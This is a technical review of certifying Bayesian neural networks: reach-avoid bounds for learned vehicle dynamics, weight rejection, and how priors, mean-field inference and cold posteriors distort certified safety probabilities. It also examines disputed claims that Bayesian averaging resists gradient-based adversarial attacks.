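A certificate of "speed limit, at least 80 per cent" guarantees only that the software's output won't fall below 0.8 anywhere in the region. A driver wants to know how likely the sign is to be a speed-limit sign. The output gives that likelihood if the posterior is calibrated, meaning that events with a posterior probability of 80 per cent happen about 80 per cent of the time.

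Bayesian theory gives a condition under which this holds. Suppose some weight vector $w^*$ describes the real system exactly, and let $H$ again be the set of safe weights. Then

$$\mathrm{Prob}(w^* \in H \mid D) = \int_H p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

In a large population of systems whose true weights follow the prior and whose data follow the likelihood, 90 per cent of those with a posterior safety probability of 0.9 are safe. This result is exact, but it requires the exact posterior and a prior that matches the population of systems. The theory gives no such guarantee for a prior chosen for convenience.

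### Certifying a vehicle with learned physics

Control engineers often want the claim about the world. A reach-avoid probability is the chance that a vehicle reaches a goal region within a fixed number of steps without first entering a forbidden region. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, showed how to certify this probability when a Bayesian network has to learn the equations of motion from data. Their model is

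$$x_{k+1} = f^w(x_k, u_k) + v_k, \qquad u_k = \pi_k(x_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the vehicle's state at step $k$, such as its position and velocity, $u_k$ is the control action, $\pi_k$ is the policy that chooses the action, and $v_k$ is Gaussian noise. The network is not part of the vehicle here. It is a model of the vehicle's physics.

The calculation runs backwards from the last step, $N$. Let $V_k(x)$ be the probability of success from state $x$ at step $k$. At step $N$ it is 1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere. At earlier steps it is 1 in the goal region, 0 in the forbidden region, and otherwise

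$$V_k(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[V_{k+1}(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k = x\big],$$

where the average runs over both the noise and the weights. This average has no convenient formula, so the method divides the state space into small cells and computes a lower bound for each cell $c$. In its simplest version, outside the goal and forbidden regions, the bound is

$$K_k(c) = v \cdot \eta^{n} \int_{H_c} q(w)\, dw.$$

$H_c$ contains the weights that send every state in the cell to cells whose bound at the next step is at least $v$, for every noise value within a fixed range. The factor $\eta$ is the probability that the noise in one state variable stays within that range, and $n$ is the number of state variables. The box algorithm for $P_{\text{safe}}$ finds a subset of $H_c$, which is enough for a lower bound.

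The experiments use $\eta = 0.99$, so with four state variables $\eta^n$ is 0.961. Suppose 98 per cent of the posterior sends every state in some cell straight to the goal. That cell's bound is $0.98 \times 0.961 \approx 0.94$. If 95 per cent of the posterior sends every state in a more distant cell to cells with at least this bound, the more distant cell's bound is $0.94 \times 0.95 \times 0.961 \approx 0.86$. The noise factor alone lowers the bound by about 4 per cent a step, so a cell ten steps from the goal could have a bound of at most 0.67 even if the weights were certain.

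### A puck and an obstacle

In *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a simulated puck that must get round an obstacle to reach a goal. The state has two position and two velocity variables, and the policy controls the force on the puck in the plane. The model was a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, and they tried both a posterior of 500 HMC samples and a variational posterior. For each posterior, they certified a policy from ordinary reinforcement learning, then built a second policy by testing 100 actions in every cell and keeping the action with the highest bound. Certifying a 50-step horizon took about six hours on 90 processor cores, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

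| Policy | Posterior | Successful simulated runs | Average certified lower bound | Cells with a bound above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | HMC | 78.9% | 0.212 | 63.9% |
| Learned | Variational | 83.2% | 0.399 | 69.6% |
| Chosen to maximise the bound | HMC | 94% | 0.789 | 80.8% |
| Chosen to maximise the bound | Variational | 100% | 0.762 | 85.1% |

The puck's true equations of motion, as the appendix lists them, contain no randomness, so from a given starting point under a given policy, the real puck either always reaches the goal or never does. A certified probability of 0.4 falls short of 1 because of uncertainty about the equations, the noise term in the model and looseness in the bound, not because the puck would fail on up to 60 per cent of attempts. The looseness can be large. In a separate test with a three-layer model, Wicker and colleagues raised the average bound from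 0.621 to 0.867 just by taking more samples in the certification.

Switching from HMC to the variational posterior nearly doubled the average bound under the learned policy, although the puck's physics was the same. The policies differed somewhat, since each was learned alongside its own model, but Wicker and colleagues attribute the higher bound to the variational posterior's uncertainty, which was 5 to 10 times lower. Neither posterior used a prior that encodes knowledge of how pucks move. According to their appendix, the variational posterior came from SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that gradient descent passes through and uses no prior over weights. For HMC they used a Gaussian prior with twice the variance given by a standard rule for initialising networks, because it had worked well before.

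### Whether the model describes the real vehicle

In the supplement to the 2021 paper, Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that if the posterior is flawed, certified probabilities may not match the true ones because of a "gap between posterior belief and reality". Their example is an overly approximate inference method. A poor prior or a wrong noise model can cause the same gap even when inference is exact.

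Their experiments provide little evidence about the size of this gap. For a simulated hovercraft, they compared a certified average of 0.971 with a success rate of 1.00 over 100 trajectories, but those trajectories came from the learned model. The agreement shows that the bound is tight for the model, and would be just as close if the model predicted the hovercraft's real motion badly. The 2023 paper is unclear about where its simulations were run, since the text describes simulations on the Bayesian network, while a figure caption places those of the bound-maximising policy in the real environment. Wicker and colleagues also note in their captions that the network's uncertainty may not be well calibrated for three of the five vehicles, including the hovercraft.

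The calculation also draws new weights at every step, as Wicker and colleagues point out, whereas a real vehicle has the same physics throughout a journey. For example, a vehicle might drift one centimetre sideways per step, with left and right equally likely, under a policy that doesn't correct for the drift and with a wall four centimetres away on each side. If the model redraws the direction at every step, the vehicle hits a wall within four steps only if all four draws agree, so it is safe with probability 7/8. The real vehicle drifts the same way every time and is certain to hit a wall. A sound lower bound for the redrawn model can therefore be far too high for the real vehicle, even if the posterior over its physics is perfect.

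The error can also go in the opposite direction. If half the posterior describes vehicles that are safe at every step and half describes vehicles that fail immediately, the probability of surviving ten steps is 1/2 if the weights are fixed and 1/1024 if they are redrawn at each step.

### Rejecting weights outside a safe set

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, consider the opposite case, where the physics is known and the policy is a Bayesian network. A Gaussian posterior gives some probability to every weight vector, however extreme, so there is usually a small chance of an unsafe action. They argue that even 99.9 per cent safety is not enough if millions of vehicles are on the road. They prevent the policy from using unsafe weights instead of bounding the probability of those weights.

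The method begins with a box of weights centred on the posterior means. It then looks for an invariant, a set of states with three properties:

- it contains every possible starting state;
- it contains no unsafe state;
- from any state in the set, every weight vector in the box leads to another state in the set.

If such a set exists, the system can never leave it, so it stays safe forever. To find one, the method trains a small ordinary network to mark which states belong to the set. A solver then searches for a violation of any of the three properties. The method adds each violation to the training data and repeats the process until the solver proves that none is left or time runs out. If the proof succeeds, the method tries a larger box. When the system runs, it discards any draw outside the box and draws again.

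The proof covers every weight vector in the box, so the result no longer depends on their posterior probability. It also holds whether the policy keeps one weight sample or draws a new one at every step. The prior can't make a proven box unsafe, but one that leads to a poor posterior may still give a policy that performs badly or for which the search finds no safe box.

This guarantee requires the physics to be known and free of randomness. In the experiments, the physics was also piecewise linear so that the solver could handle it. The policies had only 16 hidden neurons and controlled systems with two or three state variables. On a collision-avoidance task, the search failed until Lechner and colleagues gave it extra training states, labelled by simulation. A failed search doesn't show that the system is unsafe, so the user may learn nothing from it.

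Rejection also removes much of the posterior. The largest boxes proven safe extended 2 standard deviations either side of the mean when only the weights after the first layer were random. When all weights were random, they extended 1.5 standard deviations for the pendulum and collision tasks and 0.5 for an unstable linear system. The pendulum policy has 65 weights, including biases. If they are independent Gaussians, a box of 1.5 standard deviations holds $0.866^{65}$ of the posterior, or about 1 part in 11,000. Sampling from the box is easy because each weight can be redrawn separately, but the deployed policy stays close to the mean network, and its spread no longer reflects the posterior's uncertainty.

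This approach does not work for reach-avoid certificates either. An engineer can reject an unsafe draw from a posterior over controllers because the controller is software. If part of a posterior over a vehicle's physics leads to a crash, removing that part from the model does not change how the vehicle behaves.

### One symbol for two distributions

The notation in this literature makes the two claims easy to confuse. Wicker and colleagues introduce $p(w \mid D)$ as the exact posterior given by Bayes' rule, but at the end of their background section they redefine the symbol as the distribution that HMC or variational inference estimates. They then define $P_{\text{safe}}$ with weights drawn from $p(w \mid D)$ and describe their bounds as "sound for the whole BNN posterior". These bounds apply to a fitted Gaussian or, with HMC, to a finite list of networks. A reader who goes straight to the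 definition will instead take the result to be the probability of safety given the data, with the prior and likelihood as the only assumptions.

Suppose the exact posterior has two separate regions of equal probability, one safe and one unsafe, and the fitted Gaussian covers only the safe one. The tool could correctly certify a value close to 1 for the Gaussian, while the exact posterior probability of safety is 1/2. In the paper's notation, both numbers are $P_{\text{safe}}$ under $p(w \mid D)$. Writing $q(w)$ for the estimated distribution distinguishes them. Both reach-avoid papers also use the exact posterior's symbol for the estimated distribution, although they note that their results hold only for the specific posterior that inference produced.

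### What each claim needs from the prior

A sound bound for the deployed system holds even if the prior is bad, though the prior affects how well the system performs and how high a bound the tool can prove. For the bound to hold, the deployed software must draw its weights from the certified distribution. If an engineer later replaces the random draws with the mean weights to save time, the certificate for the random network no longer applies.

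The certified probability can be read as a claim about the world only if the prior gives reasonable probability to functions close to the real physics and spreads the rest sensibly over the alternatives. This matters most where data are scarce, because the likelihood does little to correct the prior there. The puck's training data came mostly from the routes its policy had taken, but the certificates cover cells across the whole state space, including places the puck had hardly visited.

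Optimising the policy against the certificate makes the accuracy of the posterior matter even more, because a procedure that picks the action with the highest bound in every cell will favour actions that the model wrongly and confidently rates as safe. The rise from 0.212 to 0.789 may well reflect a better policy, since simulated success rose too, but a policy optimised this way is more exposed to errors in the posterior than one chosen without using the bound.

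## A worked example with exact numbers

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a realistic network, so it is hard to tell how much of a certified probability comes from the data, the prior or the inference method. Bayesian linear regression avoids this problem because every quantity has a formula. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to compare MFVI with the exact posterior, and its formulas are enough to compute $P_{\text{safe}}$.

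### The exact posterior

The model has $P$ weights and no hidden layers, so its output is $f^w(x) = w^\top x$. Each weight has the prior $\mathcal{N}(0, 1/a)$, where a larger $a$ means a tighter prior. The noise variance is 1. The test input is $x = (1, \dots, 1)/\sqrt{P}$, which has length 1 and involves all the weights equally. The true function is linear and equals 1 at $x$.

Every training input is a multiple $c_i x$ of the test input, and the squared lengths $c_i^2$ sum to 10. Ten copies of $x$ would do. The targets lie exactly on the true function, so the results don't depend on a random draw, although the model still allows for noise. Up to a constant, the log-posterior is

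$$\log p(w \mid D) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[10\,(1 - w^\top x)^2 + a\lVert w\rVert^2\Big].$$

This is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is Gaussian. Its inverse covariance matrix is $\Lambda = aI + 10\,xx^\top$. At the peak the gradient is zero, which requires $a w = 10(1 - w^\top x)\,x$. The mean weight vector is therefore a multiple $kx$ of the test input with $ak = 10(1-k)$, and so $k = 10/(a+10)$. For the variance, note that $\Lambda x = (a+10)x$, which gives $x^\top \Lambda^{-1} x = 1/(a+10)$. The output at $x$ follows

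$$f^w(x) \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{10}{a+10},\ \frac{1}{a+10}\right).$$

The number of weights has dropped out. With $a = 1$, the mean is 0.909 and the standard deviation is 0.302.

Now let the input region $A$ contain only $x$, and let outputs between 0.5 and 1.5 be safe. The true value of 1 is then safe. The safe weights $H$ fill a slab between two parallel planes in weight space, and the posterior mass of the slab is a difference of two values of $\Phi$, the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian:

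$$P_{\text{safe}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.5 - 0.909}{0.302}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5 - 0.909}{0.302}\right) = 0.975 - 0.087 = 0.888.$$

This value is exact, with no looseness from boxes or interval arithmetic. Widening $A$ to all inputs between $0.9x$ and $1.1x$ requires the output at $x$ to lie between 0.556 and 1.364, which lowers $P_{\text{safe}}$ to 0.814. The single input is enough for what follows.

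### The mean-field approximation

MFVI minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence to the posterior, which for means $m_j$ and variances $v_j$ is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[(m - kx)^\top \Lambda\, (m - kx) + \sum_{j} \Lambda_{jj} v_j - \sum_j \log v_j\Big].$$

The first term is smallest when $m = kx$, so MFVI keeps the exact mean. Setting the derivative with respect to $v_j$ to zero gives $v_j = 1/\Lambda_{jj}$. Each entry of $x$ has the square $1/P$, so $\Lambda_{jj} = a + 10/P$, and the variance of the output at $x$ is

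$$\sum_j x_j^2 v_j = \frac{1}{a + 10/P}.$$

The data contribute 10 to the denominator of the exact variance but only $10/P$ to that of the MFVI variance. With two weights and $a = 1$, the exact posterior gives each weight a variance of 0.545 and the pair a correlation of −0.83, because the data constrain the sum of the weights quite well but do not constrain their difference. MFVI shrinks each weight's variance to 0.167 but removes the negative correlation, so the variance of the output rises from 0.091 to 0.167.

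The result depends on the choice of coordinates. If we rotate the axes so that $x$ involves only one weight, the prior and the data describe the same functions as before, but the weights are now independent in the exact posterior. MFVI would then match that posterior perfectly and give 0.888.

### The effect of the inference method

The table shows $P_{\text{safe}}$ for $a = 1$ at two inputs. The second is a unit input orthogonal to the data, where outputs between −0.5 and 0.5 are safe. The data carry no information about the output there, so the exact posterior has the prior's mean of 0 and variance of 1.

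| Weight distribution | Output variance at $x$ | $P_{\text{safe}}$ at $x$ | $P_{\text{safe}}$ at the orthogonal input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, any $P \ge 2$ | 0.091 | 0.888 | 0.383 |
| MFVI, $P = 2$ | 0.167 | 0.768 | 0.779 |
| MFVI, $P = 10$ | 0.500 | 0.517 | 0.520 |
| MFVI, $P = 100$ | 0.909 | 0.398 | 0.400 |
| MFVI, $P = 1{,}000$ | 0.990 | 0.383 | 0.385 |

The same model, prior and data give 0.888 or 0.383 at $x$, depending only on the inference method. With 1,000 weights, MFVI gets the mean right but barely reduces the variance from its prior value of 1. Odgers and colleagues prove that the reduction vanishes as $P$ grows.

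In this example, MFVI gives every unit input the same variance, while the exact posterior variance is small along the data and large in other directions. With two weights, MFVI therefore overestimates the uncertainty at $x$ and greatly underestimates it at the orthogonal input. With 1,000 weights, its estimate is nearly right at the orthogonal input but far too high at $x$.

Excess variance lowers the certificate when the mean is well inside the safe range and raises it when the mean is outside. Suppose only outputs of at most 0.5 are safe, so the true value of 1 is unsafe. The exact posterior gives $P_{\text{safe}} = 0.087$, but MFVI with 1,000 weights gives 0.340 because its wider distribution puts more probability below 0.5.

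### The effect of the prior

We can keep this second specification, under which the truth is unsafe, and vary the prior while using exact inference throughout.

| $a$ | Prior standard deviation of the output | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | $P_{\text{safe}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.16 | 0.990 | 0.315 | 0.060 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.909 | 0.302 | 0.087 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.500 | 0.224 | 0.500 |
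| 30 | 0.18 | 0.250 | 0.158 | 0.943 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.99999 |

With $a = 100$, an unsafe system receives a certified safety probability of 0.99999. The inference and the calculation of $P_{\text{safe}}$ are both exact, so the error comes entirely from the prior, under which the true value lies ten standard deviations from the mean. The tight prior pulls the posterior mean towards zero and also narrows the posterior around the wrong value.

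Loosening the prior from $a = 1$ to $a = 0.1$ changes the certificate by less than 0.03, and even an infinitely wide prior would give 0.057. Tightening the prior by a factor of 100, however, reverses the conclusion. More data would correct for the tight prior, but the squared lengths would have to sum to about 142 instead of 10 to bring $P_{\text{safe}}$ back down to 0.087.

The evidence $p(D)$ is about 19 times higher for $a = 1$ than for $a = 100$, so a designer who compared the two priors would have good reason to prefer the looser one. A tool that receives only the posterior can't make this comparison.

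### The effect of temperature

A cold posterior raises the posterior density to the power $1/T$ with $T$ below 1. For a Gaussian, this multiplies the covariance by $T$ and leaves the mean unchanged. With $a = 1$ and the safe range from 0.5 to 1.5 again, cooling the exact posterior to $T = 0.1$ reduces the standard deviation from 0.302 to 0.095 and raises $P_{\text{safe}}$ from 0.888 to 0.99999 without any new data. At $T = 1$, reaching the same value would take about eight times as much data.

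Many variational methods sharpen only the likelihood, not the prior. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) points out that in linear regression this tempering also moves the mean. At $T = 0.1$ it is equivalent to counting every data point ten times, which gives a mean of 0.990 and a $P_{\text{safe}}$ above 0.999999.

Cooling pushes $P_{\text{safe}}$ towards 1 if the posterior mean is safe and towards 0 if it is not, so it makes the certificate worse when the mean is on the wrong side of the safety limit. With the prior $a = 30$ and only outputs up to 0.5 counted as safe, the posterior mean is 0.25, although the true output is above the limit. Cooling to $T = 0.1$ then raises the false certificate from 0.943 to 0.9999997.

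There is a better argument for cooling MFVI, whose variance at $x$ is too large to begin with. The temperature that restores the exact variance there is

$$T = \frac{a + 10/P}{a + 10},$$

which is about 0.092 for $a = 1$ and $P = 1{,}000$. At this temperature, $P_{\text{safe}}$ at $x$ returns from 0.383 to 0.888. The same temperature corrects the variance at every multiple of $x$, so an engineer who tuned $T$ on held-out data resembling the training data would see nothing wrong.

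The correction fails at the orthogonal input. Before cooling, MFVI gave 0.385 there, close to the exact value of 0.383. Cooling to a temperature of 0.092 raises the MFVI value to 0.903. The output at this input is as uncertain as it was before training, but the certificate now makes it look probably safe.

No single temperature matches the exact variance at both inputs. With 1,000 weights, the matching temperature is $T = 0.092$ at $x$ and $T = 1.01$ at the orthogonal input. With two weights, the values are 0.55 and 6, so the orthogonal input requires a much warmer posterior.

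### What carries over to neural networks

Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, prove that the exact posterior over functions converges to a Gaussian-process posterior as the layers grow wider. In regression with Gaussian noise, a very wide network's output at any one input is therefore approximately Gaussian, and the formula with two values of $\Phi$ from the exact half of the example applies again. Too tight a prior can cause the same kind of false confidence in these networks.

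The algebra also applies to a network's linear approximation around its trained weights. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, show that this approximation turns a Bayesian network into a generalised linear model, with the gradient of the output with respect to the weights in place of $x$. An input is then "orthogonal to the data" if its gradient is orthogonal to the gradients at the training inputs, which nobody can judge by looking at the input. However, the resulting probabilities describe only the linear model. Wicker and colleagues object to certifying a network through a Gaussian-process approximation because the guarantee would likewise cover only the approximation. They add that a network's outputs are generally not Gaussian even when its weights are.

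Odgers and colleagues report preliminary evidence that MFVI also inflates the output variance of real networks. They trained two networks of depth 2 on a sine-shaped data set, one with layers of 16 units and the other with layers of 512. Both means fitted the data reasonably well, but the larger network had much wider uncertainty bands in regions with training data. Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, found severe underfitting with an even simpler approximation, in which all weights share one variance. A large image network fine-tuned on 1,000 photographs classified 28.6 per cent of test images correctly. When they multiplied the likelihood term by the ratio of weights to photographs, accuracy rose to 87.3 per cent.

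MFVI preserves the mean in the linear example, but not in every network. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some activation functions, including the hyperbolic tangent, the best MFVI solution loses the mean as well and returns to the prior as the network widens. The proof doesn't cover the ReLU, and its bounds are too loose for networks of ordinary width. If this happened in the linear example, the output at $x$ would have mean 0 and variance 1, and $P_{\text{safe}}$ for the range from 0.5 to 1.5 would be 0.242. Multiplying that variance by 0.092 would only concentrate the distribution around the wrong value. If outputs were safe only up to 0.5, the unsafe system would then get a certificate of 0.95.

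Simply adjusting the temperature may not fix the problem in a network. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (Zhang and Randrianarisoa, 2026) shows that in wide two-layer linear networks, the tempering schedules it studies can restore the exact mean or the exact variance but not both. The paper does not settle whether cold posteriors would do better. Cooling keeps the peak of any posterior in place, but it can still move the average prediction when the posterior is not Gaussian.

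A verification tool's loose bounds would add to these errors. In the linear example with 1,000 weights, a box of 4 standard deviations around the MFVI mean lets the output at $x$ move by up to 126 in either direction. The box algorithm would therefore certify a lower bound of practically zero for a distribution whose true $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.383.

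## How the prior moves a certificate

A verification tool receives only the weight distribution $q(w)$, so the prior can change a certificate only by changing $q(w)$. There are three routes:

- The prior shifts the mean function, which can carry the averaged prediction across a safety limit.
- It sets the spread of the weights that the data do not constrain, which changes how many of the sampled networks are safe.
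- Through that spread it loosens or tightens the computed bound, because a wider distribution needs wider boxes.

Changing the mean or the spread changes the true $P_{\text{safe}}$, while looseness affects only the gap between that value and the bound. In the linear example, where an over-tight prior gave an unsafe system a $P_{\text{safe}}$ of 0.99999, most of the error came from the mean. The spread can matter more in neural networks, because the training data often leave many weights unconstrained.

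### Weights that the data do not constrain

In MNIST, the pixels in the corners are black in every training image. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, use these dead pixels to explain why accurate Bayesian inference can do worse than ordinary training when the inputs change. Let $v$ be a weight that connects a dead pixel to a hidden neuron, and let $u$ stand for all the other weights. In training, $v$ only ever multiplies zero, so the likelihood does not depend on it. If the prior makes $v$ independent of $u$, then

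$$p(u, v \mid D) \ \propto\ p(D \mid u)\, p(u)\, p(v),$$

and the posterior of $v$ is simply its prior, however many images the training set contains. Ordinary training with weight decay sets $v$ to zero.

If all the training inputs satisfy some linear equation, the posterior of the matching combination of first-layer weights and offset is the same as its prior, provided the prior is an independent Gaussian. Dead pixels, which are zero in every training image, are a special case. Izmailov and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST by projecting HMC samples onto directions in which the images hardly vary. The projections followed the prior almost exactly. Convolutional networks have the same weakness when all the small patches of the training images satisfy a linear equation.

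A rough calculation shows how the prior affects a certificate. Suppose 100 dead pixels feed a hidden neuron, their weights have prior standard deviation $\sigma$, and each pixel can change by 0.1 in either direction within the input region $A$. In a network drawn from the exact posterior, the worst change to those pixels shifts the neuron's input by 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, which is $8\sigma$ on average. More images of the same kind would not reduce this shift. The box algorithm is looser still. If its box extends 4 standard deviations either side of each sampled weight, interval propagation bounds the shift at $48\sigma$.

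MFVI should behave the same way, because only its KL term depends on $v$, and that term is smallest when the fitted distribution of $v$ equals the prior. This casts doubt on some published certificates. The digit-recognition networks from the 2020 box-algorithm paper had posterior standard deviations around $10^{-5}$. If that figure also holds for the weights on dead pixels, either the priors were just as narrow or the fitting stopped far short of its optimum. In the second case, the certificates hardly reflect the prior.

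Izmailov and colleagues measured accuracy, not certified bounds. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, a 20-layer network averaged over HMC samples classified 44 per cent correctly, compared with 69 per cent for ordinary training. On clean images, the Bayesian network was better by more than 5 points. Among small convolutional networks trained on MNIST and tested on photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian ones were almost 20 points less accurate. The researchers expect similar trouble when the training set is very small, because the training inputs then happen to be constant along more directions.

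Deep ensembles and SWAG are much more accurate on changed inputs, because they stay close to the weights that ordinary training finds. A certificate computed from such an approximation may therefore be higher than the exact posterior would support. Linear models avoid the accuracy loss, since their averaged prediction equals the prediction at the peak weights, but their outputs still spread. In the linear example, the output at the orthogonal input kept its full prior variance, and $P_{\text{safe}}$ was only 0.383.

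The proposed remedy is a prior called EmpCov, which gives the first-layer weights of each neuron the distribution

$$\mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Along a direction in which the inputs never vary, $\Sigma$ contributes nothing and the prior variance is just $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the $48\sigma$ in the calculation above would be 0.48, compared with 48 under a standard Gaussian. EmpCov uses the training inputs but not their labels. It improved accuracy on most of the corrupted test sets and brought the Bayesian networks close to deep ensembles, although they still lost to ordinary training on images with altered contrast. For the convolutional network on MNIST it helped little until Izmailov and colleagues added another prior that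 constrains the sum of the weights.

EmpCov would probably raise certificates too, but it would do so by assuming that variation absent from the training data doesn't matter. That is reasonable for camera noise in the corner of a picture, but not if something important can appear there after deployment. EmpCov could also make it harder to certify that a network stays uncertain about nonsense inputs, since the spread it removes helps with that kind of certificate.

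### The theory that Bayesian networks resist gradient attacks

A much more optimistic claim also depends on unconstrained weights, namely that Bayesian averaging makes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input vanish. Carbone and colleagues (2020) argued this in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, as did Bortolussi and colleagues in later work. Most adversarial attacks follow this gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in the direction that raises the loss, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps while staying inside the allowed region.

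Natural images occupy a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. A network that fits the data perfectly everywhere on this surface has no loss gradient along it, so an attack has to leave it. The data do not determine how the network slopes in directions off the surface. If every network that slopes upwards there has an equally probable counterpart that slopes downwards, the gradients average to zero. The proof needs unlimited data, a network flexible enough to fit them, the exact posterior and an uninformative prior, so that nothing favours one slope over its opposite. Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), several of whom also worked on the proof, concede in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* that nobody can check these assumptions in practice.

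It may seem odd that the same free weights should protect a network from attacks and ruin its accuracy on noisy images. A single neuron shows how both can happen. Let its output be $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 + v\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the size of a change away from the surface and $v$ has a standard Gaussian distribution. Averaged over $v$, the output is

$$\Phi(1/|\delta|) + |\delta|\,\phi(1/|\delta|),$$

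where $\phi$ is the Gaussian density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. The average has zero slope at $\delta = 0$ and is still 1.000 at $\delta = 0.1$, so a gradient attack that starts from the clean image gets no guidance. But the average is 1.08 at $\delta = 1$ and 1.76 at $\delta = 3$. A small push does almost nothing, while heavy noise changes the prediction a great deal.

Even if the theory holds, it offers little to a certificate, which needs a bound over a region rather than a zero gradient at one point. The gradients also cancel only when averaged across networks. Each sampled network still has its own slope, and $P_{\text{safe}}$ counts networks one at a time. Widening the prior to make it less informative would make those slopes steeper.

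The experiments that accompanied the theory are unreliable because their published code had three faults, which Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) identified in *Attacking Bayes*. The code averaged the gradients of the individual networks instead of using the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction, which gives a stronger attack. Very large class scores caused numerical overflow, which turned many gradients into zeros. The code also applied the softmax twice. The table shows accuracy on attacked MNIST images before and after the corrections.

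| Posterior | Attack | Originally reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC | PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational | PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks and attacked them with PGD. On MNIST, pixel changes of up to 0.3 cut the accuracy of an HMC network from 99.3 to 0.6 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent for an ordinary network. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar data set of clothing images, changes of up to 0.1 left the HMC network with 6.7 per cent accuracy and the ordinary network with 8.0 per cent. They found no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks under smaller changes either.

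They dispute only the claim that the theory describes real networks. Their study measured attack success and compared inference methods, so it does not show whether another prior would help. A successful attack proves that the decision is not robust, so for the networks they attacked, a sound tool could certify correct decisions on at most 0.6 per cent of those MNIST images at that size of change.

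### Prior variance and the steepness of the function

A designer who keeps the default Gaussian prior still has to choose its variance, and this controls how steep the network's functions can be. The usual measure of steepness is a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that

$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

A small Lipschitz constant can give a certificate directly. If each class score has Lipschitz constant $L$ and the top class leads every other class by a margin $m$, then no input change smaller than $m/(2L)$ can alter the decision.

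A weight matrix stretches distances by at most its norm, and a ReLU does not stretch them, so the product of the matrix norms is a Lipschitz constant for the network. Under the default prior, each norm is proportional to $\sigma$. With four weight matrices, raising the prior variance tenfold multiplies the product by $(\sqrt{10})^4 = 100$.

Blaas and Roberts (2021), in *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness*, extend this argument to averaged predictions and ask whether a smaller prior variance makes a trained Bayesian network harder to attack. They argue that it reduces every mean and every spread in the MFVI solution. To prove this, they examine the gradient at the solution for the original prior variance, one parameter at a time. This shows how each parameter would start to move, but not where all of them end up together, so that step is better treated as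 a heuristic that the experiments support.

They used 5,000 training and 1,000 test images from both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The networks had three hidden layers of 32, 64 and 32 units. They fitted each network by MFVI under prior variances from 0.01 to 10, averaged 100 sampled networks for each prediction, and repeated this with five random seeds. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the averaged gradient might vanish, they also attacked the network at the posterior mean, and reported the strongest of three PGD variants. Steepness in the table is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two test images.

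| Data set | Prior variance | Steepness before training | Steepness after training | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under attack | Decisions unchanged by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 100.0% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 94.5% | 23.6% | 28.3% |
| MNIST | 1 | 126.2 | 7.6 | 94.8% | 30.9% | 35.7% |
| MNIST | 10 | 13,416.7 | 32.6 | 93.3% | 20.5% | 25.4% |
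| Fashion-MNIST | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 100.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 83.4% | 6.2% | 16.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 203.3 | 12.7 | 82.7% | 8.3% | 17.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 20,818.4 | 32.3 | 80.5% | 8.8% | 18.2% |

Raising the prior variance from 1 to 10 increased steepness before training by factors of 106 and 102, close to the predicted 100. After training, the same increase in variance raised steepness only about fourfold on MNIST and less than threefold on Fashion-MNIST. Training on the data therefore removes most, but not all, of the prior's effect on steepness.

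A flatter function did not reliably resist attack. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was highest at a variance of 1, not at the smallest variance. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under attack was below 9 per cent at every variance tested, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

At a variance of 0.01 the networks learned nothing and gave the same answer for every image. No attack can change a constant answer, so a specification that only requires a stable decision would hold for every image, while one that requires the correct class would hold for about one in ten. A designer who tuned the prior to maximise certified stability could end up with such a network.

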